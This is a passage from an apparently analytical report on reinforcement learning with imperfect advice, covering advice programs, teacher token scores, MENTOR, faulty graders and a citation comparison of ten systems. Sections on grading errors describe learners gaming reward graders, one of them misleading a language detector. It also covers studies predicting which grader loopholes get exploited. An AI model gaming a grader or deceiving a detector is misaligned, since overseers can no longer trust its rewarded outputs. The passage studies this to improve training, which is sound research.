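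Both kinds of learner also followed the advice during exploration. At the start, a quarter of their actions came from the advice and a quarter were random, and each share fell to 2.5% over the first fifth of training. Comparing the two learners is therefore good evidence about the effect of the starting values. It doesn't show how much of the gain over the unadvised learner came from those values and how much from advised exploration. Separating the two would take a run with advised exploration and ordinary starting values.

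Some other comparison runs are missing too, such as one against a DQN learner with an exploration bonus, which would have been harder to beat than a plain DQN learner that never starts learning. Any count of what the method requires should include the 400 preliminary episodes and some human effort. The researchers watched how each program behaved and sent the model corrections, about six times for the longest task they tried, though they describe the human effort as effectively zero.

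### Random damage and plausible mistakes

Random actions may be an unusually mild kind of damage. MiniGrid has seven actions, so an agent facing the key has a one-in-seven chance of picking it up at random, and if it wanders off, the undamaged rules bring it back. After ten tries it has a 79% chance of having succeeded. A rule that always tries to open the key instead of picking it up would fail all ten times and give the learner no successes to learn from.

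Language models tend to make the second kind of mistake. When Kadkol and Wong had the model write advice programs that used only the learner's limited view, some walked in loops or alternated between the same few actions. To imitate advice of varying quality, they wrote three programs by hand. The worst reacted only to the square directly ahead and never checked whether the agent was carrying the key, so it might try the door before picking up the key. In UnlockPickup, learners that started from this program earned almost no reward for 0.5 million steps and levelled off near 0.1. Learners that started from the two better programs began at around 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving.

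This result fits the idea that consistent errors are harder to recover from, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The bad program differed from the others in several ways, and these learners copied actions, the approach that also did badly with random damage. On two easier tasks, learners reached similar returns within a million steps whichever of the three programs they used. A direct test would keep value warmstart and the eight sub-skills, but replace "go to the box" with a rule that consistently sends the agent somewhere else.

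## Advice when the learner is itself a language model

In the experiments described so far, a language model advised a separate and usually much smaller network. In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly trained language models themselves by reinforcement learning, often with advice from another model. The learner answers a mathematics or programming problem one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the text so far is the state. The reward usually comes at the end, when a grader (a program, a set of tests or another language model) accepts or rejects the answer.

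A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the learner write several answers to the same problem. It then computes an advantage for each one:

A = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Training makes the tokens of answers that score above average more likely. If every answer to a problem fails, the rewards are all equal and the learner gains nothing from that problem. This is the familiar problem of sparse rewards, and researchers have again turned to advice to address it. A stronger model can supply demonstrations, score each token, or grade answers that no program can check.

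A fallible source still steers the learner, as in the 1990s, but a language model can read advice and reason about it, which a network that estimates Q-values can't do. It has also learned from much the same kind of text as its advisor, so the two may share misconceptions. When the advisor is the grader, its mistakes become part of the reward, as bugs in reward code do.

### Correcting a teacher's token scores

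A teacher model that scores every token gives the learner much more guidance than a single score at the end. A token usually scores high when the teacher would have been more likely than the learner to write it. The score therefore measures resemblance to the teacher, so a correct but unusual solution can score badly.

TRAC, a method presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference in 2026, adjusts a teacher's token-level rewards because teachers are not perfect oracles. Another method from the same year corrects the scores with a verifier's verdicts. In *Beyond Teacher Likelihood* (2026), the corrected score of a token is

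A′ = A + βcρ

where A is the teacher's score, ρ is a correction for the whole answer, c is the token's share of that correction and β sets its strength. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens 0.4 and −0.2, but the answer is wrong and its correction is −0.5. With β and both shares at 1, the scores become −0.1 and −0.7. The shares are always positive, so the correction moves every token of an answer in the same direction. It can lower a wrong answer that the teacher liked, but it can't locate the mistaken line, and the paper warns against reading the quantity behind the shares as a measure of whether a token is correct. The correction is cheap, since it needs no further pass through either model.

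*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) weights the teacher's rewards by their reliability and makes them add up to zero within each step of interaction. If the three tokens in a step receive +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, the total for the attempt is unchanged, so the environment's ranking of complete attempts stays the same even when the teacher is wrong. The sum is zero only if all the tokens in a step share the same scaling and the same gate on the teacher's influence. The aim resembles that of potential-based shaping, but the protection is narrower because the teacher's scores also enter the update separately, token by token, so a mistaken teacher can still favour the wrong tokens within an attempt.

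Reweighting doesn't help when the teacher has nothing useful to add. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that an exploring learner may write text far from anything its teacher would write, and the teacher's scores then become uniformly low. It proposes having the teacher continue the learner's unfinished answer, alongside a reward for the outcome.

*Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the learner's success rate on each problem to decide when to give demonstrations. The learner first tries the problem unaided. If its success rate is at or below a threshold, the next attempts start from the opening of an expert's answer, and later attempts can start from longer openings, up to the complete answer. The program only has to count the learner's failures on that problem, whereas Torrey and Taylor's teacher had to judge from its own Q-values which states were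 important.

### Filtering guidance by its outcome

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger claim, that training can filter out misleading guidance automatically. In their method, MENTOR, an expert model helps to write some of the answers. The probability of each next token is

P = (1 − w) × P_learner + w × P_expert, with w = min(1, H/γ)

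where H is the learner's uncertainty about the next token and γ is a threshold that only about 5% of tokens exceed. If γ is 2 and H is 0.1, the expert has a weight of 5%. If H is 2 or more, the expert chooses alone. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison set their weight by the advisor's uncertainty, while MENTOR sets it by the learner's, so it gives advice where the learner seems to need it, whether or not the expert knows better.

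The filter is in the advantage of an answer written with the expert's help:

A = α × max(0, R − average reward of the learner's unaided answers) / range of rewards

The weight α falls from 1 to 0 over 120 training steps. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and α is 1. A correct guided answer then has an advantage of 0.75 if the learner solves one problem in four unaided, but only 0.25 if it solves three in four. A wrong guided answer always has an advantage of 0, so it doesn't affect training. Jiang and colleagues conclude that even an expert who only misleads would leave the learner no worse off than under ordinary GRPO.

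MENTOR raised the average score over nine benchmarks by about 3 to 4 points for each of three models. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 76.8% under ordinary GRPO, 79.4% with guided answers mixed in, and 81.4% when the new advantage was also added. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the three figures were 14.2%, 14.6% and 18.3%. The new advantage evidently matters, although these results don't separate the effect of the filter from that of the fading weight.

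The fading itself seems to help. With α fixed at 1, accuracy was 78.2% on MATH and 13.9% on AIME24. The AIME24 result is 0.3 points below ordinary GRPO, which contradicts the paper's statement that guidance helped at every setting, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

The argument for the filter assumes that the reward is correct. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and 15% of wrong ones. If 20% of guided answers are right, then out of every 100, the grader accepts 20 right answers and 12 wrong ones. With a worse expert, where only 5% of guided answers are right, about three-quarters of the accepted answers are wrong. The learner needs the filter most when the expert is bad, but the filter is also least reliable then.

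The reward in the experiments didn't quite meet the assumption either. It combined correctness with a bonus for using the required format, weighted 9 to 1 for the Qwen models and 8 to 2 for Llama. If a Llama learner's unaided answers are all wrong and half are badly formatted, they earn 0.1 on average. A wrong guided answer in the right format earns 0.2, so training reinforces it. The effect is small and should disappear once the learner has mastered the format, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

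Even a perfect grader checks only complete answers, so if the expert steers the learner into a poor step and the learner recovers, the poor step gets as much credit as the recovery. A useless expert would also waste time, because a training step took 627 seconds with MENTOR and 244 with GRPO. Jiang and colleagues used capable experts throughout, so their results don't test the claim about misleading experts. Training with a deliberately damaged expert would test it, as Kadkol and Wong did with damaged advice programs.

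### When grading errors average out

A grader can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Random errors tend to average out. A grader that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones still gives right answers an average reward 0.6 higher than wrong ones, so the training signal is weaker but still favours right answers. Most earlier studies modelled errors as random and concluded that they mainly slow training.

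Real graders often repeat the same mistake on the same kind of answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in a grader for sums with decimal numbers, whose true answers they could always compute. They trained two models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters for 500 steps. With a correct grader, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 90%.

| Error in the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
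|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Longer delay, then improvement |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts close answers on one side only | Worse than accepting them on both sides |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain word | Stops early or collapses, depending on the word |

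In early advice-taking systems, mistaken prohibitions were probably the more lasting errors. When the learner was a language model, mistaken approval did the more lasting damage, because a model that exploits a false positive keeps earning reward for the mistake, as the agent that loitered by the key did. A false negative usually leaves the model other acceptable ways to give the right answer. When the grader rejected English, one model switched to Chinese and the other found a way to mislead the language detector. But if a grader rejected every answer in some subject, the learner could make no progress in that subject.

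Whether accuracy stalled or collapsed depended on the style of working that came with the rewarded word, because the models didn't simply insert the word into their usual answers. One word came with an ordinary style, so accuracy stopped improving but did not collapse. Another came with a style that produced wrong sums, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the advantages that answers containing a pattern have under a correct grader. Common patterns with a negative average led to collapse, while those with a positive average usually led to an early plateau.

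The grader's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. Accepting close answers only above or only below the correct value is a smaller error than accepting them on both sides, but it did more harm, apparently because it pushed the model consistently towards overestimates or underestimates.

Using a correct grader every tenth step mostly prevented the early plateau, but preventing collapse required one every second step. In most cases the models kept the habit the faulty grader rewarded and learned to combine it with correct working. A designer who can afford a correct grader only occasionally may still get much of its benefit if the faulty one doesn't reward behaviour that spoils the answer.

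### Errors in a real set of tests

Planted errors can be worse than natural ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied natural errors in a widely used set of programming tasks, which accepts some wrong programs because it has only about three tests per task. Zhang preregistered the main analysis and trained two groups of learners on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five seeds per group. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters.

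The weak tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but this barely affected what the learners could do afterwards. The group trained on the larger set of tests was only 0.20 points ahead on new tasks (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74), even though these were scored with the larger set, which if anything favoured that group. Both groups outperformed the untrained model, so the small gap doesn't mean that training failed in both.

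Many of the apparent errors came from faults in the larger set of tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that had earned reward and then failed the larger set, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. An earlier version of the audit rules had put the share at 68.8%. A stricter grader can also be wrong, and treating every disagreement as the weaker grader's error would have roughly doubled the count of wrongly rewarded programs.

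The difference from the planted errors probably comes from how many tasks reward the same bad habit. Egashira and colleagues' faulty grader rewarded the same word on every problem, whereas a weak programming test accepts a particular wrong program for a particular task, which is of little use on the next one. Zhang also found that the untrained models already wrote much the same wrong programs, and that these programs' share of the reward didn't grow during training. This evidence comes from small models and short runs, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models.

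### Predicting which errors a learner will exploit

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The tasks with more of these programs were largely the ones where wrong programs later earned reward (rank correlation 0.80). On the tasks the check flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the others. The check requires no training, but it only identifies where errors will occur, not how much harm they will do.

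Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, make a similar prediction for language models that act as graders. They argue that a learner can exploit a grader's error only if it sometimes writes answers that trigger the error and the grader accepts them. They call the product of these two rates exposure. At 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and fools the grader 60% of the time earns reward about three times per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of answers and fools the grader 95% of the time earns reward about 0.7 times per step. The learner should pick up the first pattern sooner, even though the second is more likely to fool the grader when it appears.

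In 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven graders, the learner came to exploit a grader's error. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest acceptance rate in 6, and the highest frequency in 2. Predictions recorded before training were right in nine of ten further runs. Exposure predicts only which pattern the learner exploits first. In several runs, the learner later made more use of another pattern that the grader accepted more often.

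A grader's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether learners would exploit it. Of two closely related graders, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3% in only one. Difficulty also mattered, since no learner exploited an error on easy problems. On a hard problem, a wrongly accepted answer may be the only one rewarded, so training reinforces it strongly. If one answer in a group of eight is accepted, its advantage is about 2.5, but if six are accepted, each has an advantage of about 0.5.

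To study exploitation, Lyu and colleagues had to make it more likely. They put the bad patterns into the learner's earlier training, replacing about a quarter of the examples in most runs. Learners without this preparation exploited nothing within 300 steps. The study therefore gives much stronger support to the method of ranking errors than to any estimate of how often exploitation happens in practice.

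Both checks need something more trustworthy than the grader, such as a larger set of tests or known answers. Another language model may not be enough. In an exploratory test of two frontier models, Zhang found that both were weak at recognising their own wrongly accepted programs, and even the better of the two was far more successful with a weaker model's mistakes. This may be because a model has the same blind spots when judging programs as when writing them, or because stronger models make subtler mistakes. A test designed to isolate the effect of a model judging its own work was inconclusive.

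### Reading advice and doubting it

A learner that can read might recognise bad advice without acting on it. If a manual mentions a door that the agent can't see, a language model could conclude that the manual is out of date. An agent that receives the same advice only as a raised Q-value has to walk to where the door should be, probably many times, to learn that the advice is wrong.

*Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRAGE, a benchmark that tests how well language-model agents cope with guidance that may be incomplete, outdated or meant for a different situation. The guidance may be a manual, a demonstration, an example retrieved from memory, a general rule of thumb or the agent's own notes from earlier attempts. A program generates navigation, cooking and game environments and varies both the environment and how faithful and relevant the guidance is. Other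 tasks use WebArena, a collection of realistic websites, with noisy or vague instructions extracted from demonstrations.

Fu and colleagues report critical failures in the agents they tested, so being able to read guidance is evidently not enough to make an agent discount it reliably. An agent that reads may still be better at rejecting bad advice than one that can't, or it may be worse, because a fluent explanation can make a mistake more convincing. A researcher could test this by giving two copies of the same agent the same advice, showing one the full text and its source and the other only the recommended action, and comparing how much each copy's performance drops as the advice gets worse.

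## What published systems took from the earlier research

Many systems that take advice from a language model resemble advice-taking agents built before 2013. DECKARD, for example, corrects a faulty recipe by trial and error, much as Maclin and Shavlik's agents weakened a faulty rule. But two groups can arrive at the same design separately, so a resemblance doesn't show that the later researchers learned from the earlier ones. The later papers' reference lists are better evidence, though still indirect.

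The table below is this report's own classification of ten chosen papers, not a survey, and another reader might classify some of them differently. The last column records which of four earlier works appear in each paper: Maclin and Shavlik on rules in a neural network, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) on potential-based shaping, *Policy Shaping* on weighing human feedback, and Torrey and Taylor on limited advice. "Undetermined" means the answer could be yes or no.

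| Paper | Is the advice checked before use? | Can the task reward overrule it? | Does its weight depend on measured reliability? | Tested with deliberately bad advice? | Which of the four does it cite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues (ELLM) | No, the system only removes repeats | Only after pretraining | No | No, but with faulty captions | None |
| Nottingham and colleagues (DECKARD) | No, only during use | Yes, experience corrects the recipes | Partly, through a count of failed attempts | Yes | None |
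| Xie and colleagues (Text2Reward) | Only that the code runs | Not within a run; a viewer can request a rewrite | No | Not in the main experiments | Ng and colleagues |
| Ma and colleagues (Eureka) | Yes, by trial training | Not within a run; a success measure selects the code | No weight; each program is kept or dropped | Not in the main experiments | None |
| Bhambri and colleagues | Yes, in one of two conditions | Yes, if the shaping meets its conditions | No | Undetermined | Ng and colleagues, judging by the description; others undetermined |
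| Zhou and colleagues | No outside check | Yes, once the guidance fades | No, preset schedule | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Shoaeinaeini and Harrison | No, only an uncertainty estimate | Partly; a confident advisor keeps its influence | No, it depends on the model's own uncertainty | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, by trial training | Not within a run; poor results trigger a rewrite | No weight; each program passes or fails | Undetermined | Undetermined |
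| Shihab and colleagues | Yes, against the learner's value estimates | Yes | Only indirectly; both advisors got the same margin | Yes | Torrey and Taylor; others undetermined |
| Kadkol and Wong | Yes, a person watched the program run | Yes | Partly, through the starting Q-values | Yes | None |

In all ten systems, something other than the language model can eventually correct the advice. This is usually the task reward or a separate measure of success, but in Text2Reward it is a person. Correction by experience is therefore the most widely shared of the older lessons, although the three systems that write reward code correct that code only between training runs. Fewer systems check the advice before using it. Five check more than whether the code runs, and one of those does so in only half of its conditions.

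### What the citations carried over

The last column is complete for five papers. Four of them cite none of the earlier works, and the fifth, Text2Reward, cites only Ng and colleagues. Of the five papers with incomplete entries, one appears to cite Ng and colleagues and another cites Torrey and Taylor. None of the ten papers is known to cite Maclin and Shavlik.

Bhambri and colleagues put the work they cite to direct use. They credit an earlier paper with the guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the best policies, which fits Ng and colleagues, and they build their extra reward on that model. But they leave out the discount factor and, for plans made of individual moves, give potentials to pairs of states and actions:

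F = Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The learner then has to add these potentials back when it compares actions. Behboudian and colleagues had found this step to be wrong in an earlier method, so a designer can cite the right theorem and still miss one of its conditions.

Xie and colleagues cite the 1999 paper in their first sentence as a general reference for reward shaping, but they do not use its formula. Neither did the human experts whose rewards they compared with GPT-4's. In the expert code for Push Chair, the robot gets 2 points for every step that its grippers are close to the upright chair. If the formula used that score as its potential, with a discount factor of 0.95 (one of the values used in the experiments), the robot would get 1.9 points on arrival, lose 0.1 for each further step there, and lose 2 on leaving. The expert code instead follows a rule of thumb, giving more points at each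 later stage so that the robot usually gains by moving on.

GPT-4 learned to write rewards in stages when the prompt included an example of expert code. Without one, it tended to add up the rewards for all the stages at once, which worked less well on several tasks. The new system therefore picked up some human practice from code, an influence that a reference list would not show.

Shihab and colleagues build on the earlier research they cite. Like Torrey and Taylor, they ask when advice is worth having and compare a selective method with giving the advice early. The older result favoured giving advice at well-chosen moments, but Shihab and colleagues did not reliably find the same.

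Shoaeinaeini and Harrison use a modified form of policy shaping, which they describe as combining the learner's action probabilities with a second set based on feedback, typically by weighted multiplication. Their system adds the two sets instead, which lets a confidently wrong advisor keep its influence. It has not been determined whether they cite the 2013 paper, but they clearly knew the technique.

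### Similar methods by other routes

A missing citation doesn't prove that researchers were unaware of a paper, since they may have known it and left it out. They may also have reached a similar method through a different literature, and the papers that cite none of the four show several such routes.

Eureka's came from research on reward design and evolutionary search. Ma and colleagues adopt a definition that Singh, Lewis and Barto published in 2010, in which the designer looks for the reward R that maximises

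F(A(R))

Here A is the learning algorithm, which turns a reward into a policy, and F is the separate measure of task success. Eureka uses F to evaluate whole programs, roughly as the early networks used the task reward to evaluate individual rules, but the idea could have come from outside advice-taking research.

Eureka's search also has precedents. Ma and colleagues cite work by Niekum, Barto and Spector from 2010, and two later papers, on finding rewards by evolution. They say these methods adjusted only the parameters of a reward template, while a language model can rewrite the whole program. Eureka generates many candidates, keeps the best and varies it, which is ordinary evolutionary practice. This practice led Eureka to test advice before using it, which is one of the lessons of the earlier research.

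Du and colleagues came from research on intrinsic motivation, which studies what an agent should practise when it has no task reward. They expect an intrinsic reward to help if it is easier to optimise than the task reward and well aligned with it. They leave out Ng and colleagues, whose potential-based shaping doesn't require such alignment. The guarantee for that shaping is useless during ELLM's pretraining, which has no task reward. If shaping were the only reward, every policy would earn the same total from a given starting state, and the learner would have nothing to learn.

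ELLM also complicates the lesson that experience should overrule advice. When Du and colleagues continued training the pretrained Crafter agents on a new task, the agents often lost useful skills early on. They suggest this was probably because the new task gave less reward than the agents had learned to expect, so training lowered the value of their usual actions. Maclin and Shavlik relied on this process to remove bad rules, but here it removed useful skills because the scale and frequency of the rewards had changed. A lower learning rate, frozen network layers, rescaled rewards and less initial exploration each helped somewhat, but they slowed learning or reduced final performance.

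DECKARD is probably the clearest case of an old idea reappearing without a citation. Nottingham and colleagues proposed that if a language model guides exploration during training, the model's accuracy need not limit the final policy. Maclin's thesis similarly aimed to let teachers give instructions that were only partly correct. Nottingham and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to apply language to exploration by having a language model predict how an environment works and then verifying the predictions through experience. That may well be true, since the claim is limited to language models, but the broader idea of giving a learner imperfect knowledge and correcting it through experience is much older. Their paper does cite an earlier related system, published in 2011 by Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, that learned to play a game with the help of the game's manual.

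Published systems may also have drawn on earlier work on learning from demonstrations and from teachers. Kadkol and Wong first let their advice program play, then train a network to imitate it, and they call the advice demonstrations in their title. Zhou and colleagues call their language model a teacher. Their fading penalty for departing from the teacher's choices resembles the Wisconsin group's soft constraints, but imitating a teacher is a standard technique, so the similarity doesn't show where they got the idea.

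### Measured reliability is still missing

None of the ten systems estimates how often its advisor is right and weights each piece of advice accordingly. *Policy Shaping* used such an estimate in 2013, but the researchers supplied it.

Some of the systems partly adjust their reliance on advice to how well it has worked. DECKARD stops favouring the language model's predictions after enough failed attempts, but it does this for the whole set of candidates at once instead of weighting each prediction separately. Kadkol and Wong's starting Q-values reflect how well the advice worked in each situation, but the share of exploratory actions taken from the advice still falls on a fixed schedule.

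Shoaeinaeini and Harrison had most of what they needed for a measured weight. They say that calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, can't be evaluated in their setting because a reinforcement learner has no labelled dataset. Yet they also define two calibration scores that compare the language model's answers with those of an oracle, the source of the correct actions used to fine-tune it. One is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by confidence and computes

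ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 0.95 and are right 90% of the time, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.70 and are right half the time. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.11. The accuracy within each group is more useful for setting a weight than this total. A designer could treat the second group as 50% reliable, regardless of the model's confidence. The system in the paper uses the model's uncertainty directly, so it would give that group too much weight.

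A designer with an oracle for every state wouldn't need a language model, but a small labelled sample could be enough to set initial weights. The learner's own rewards could then update them. Sparse rewards would make updating harder, since the learner may not find out whether advice was good until many steps later.

### Bad advice and flawed starting points

Three of the ten papers test deliberately bad advice: DECKARD, Shihab and colleagues, and Kadkol and Wong. Two cite none of the four earlier works, and the third cites Torrey and Taylor, who used an expert teacher. In this small group, papers that cite the earlier research do not seem more likely to test for its central problem.

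The planted errors also differ from the ones language models make. The most common mistake in DECKARD's recipes was a wrong ingredient quantity, which did little harm because the agent often collected more than it needed. The robustness test added or removed whole requirements, which is probably harder for the agent to handle than wrong quantities but doesn't reproduce those errors.

Ma and colleagues ran a related experiment in which the person was the fallible advisor. They replaced GPT-4's first round of reward code with a human-written reward and let the search continue. They chose some tasks where the human rewards did well compared with Eureka's own and some where they did badly. On every task, the combination did better than the human reward or Eureka alone, which suggests that even a poor human reward contained useful information. They suspect that people usually know which variables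 matter but are less skilled at combining them. But the human rewards were sincere attempts, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a misleading one.

### How newer work describes the field

Surveys of language models in reinforcement learning would be a natural place to connect the old and new research, but one classification in use makes the connection easy to miss. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, citing another work, describe four roles for a language model: decision-maker, reward designer, information processor and generator of explanations. These categories group systems by what the model produces. They sensibly put Text2Reward and Eureka together, but they don't distinguish a learner that must obey from one that can reject bad advice. Surveys that use these categories may still discuss the earlier research, but whether those from 2024 to 2026 do is undetermined.

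Shoaeinaeini and Harrison connect their work to the earlier research more directly. They start from interactive reinforcement learning, in which people guide an agent as it trains, and present language models as a cheaper replacement for the human trainer. They say that language-model supervision ensures consistent, high-quality guidance, but they developed their method because such guidance can be confidently wrong. The older research on unreliable trainers is therefore relevant whether a person or a model gives the advice.

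Different vocabulary probably hides the connection too. Du and colleagues write about priors and exploration, Bhambri and colleagues about heuristics, and Ma and colleagues about reward design, so someone searching for "advice taking" could easily miss all three. Du and colleagues' ELLM paper does cite a 2019 paper with "advice" in its title, which describes ACTRCE, a method that uses a teacher's advice. However, they cite it to show that goals written in language help agents follow new instructions.
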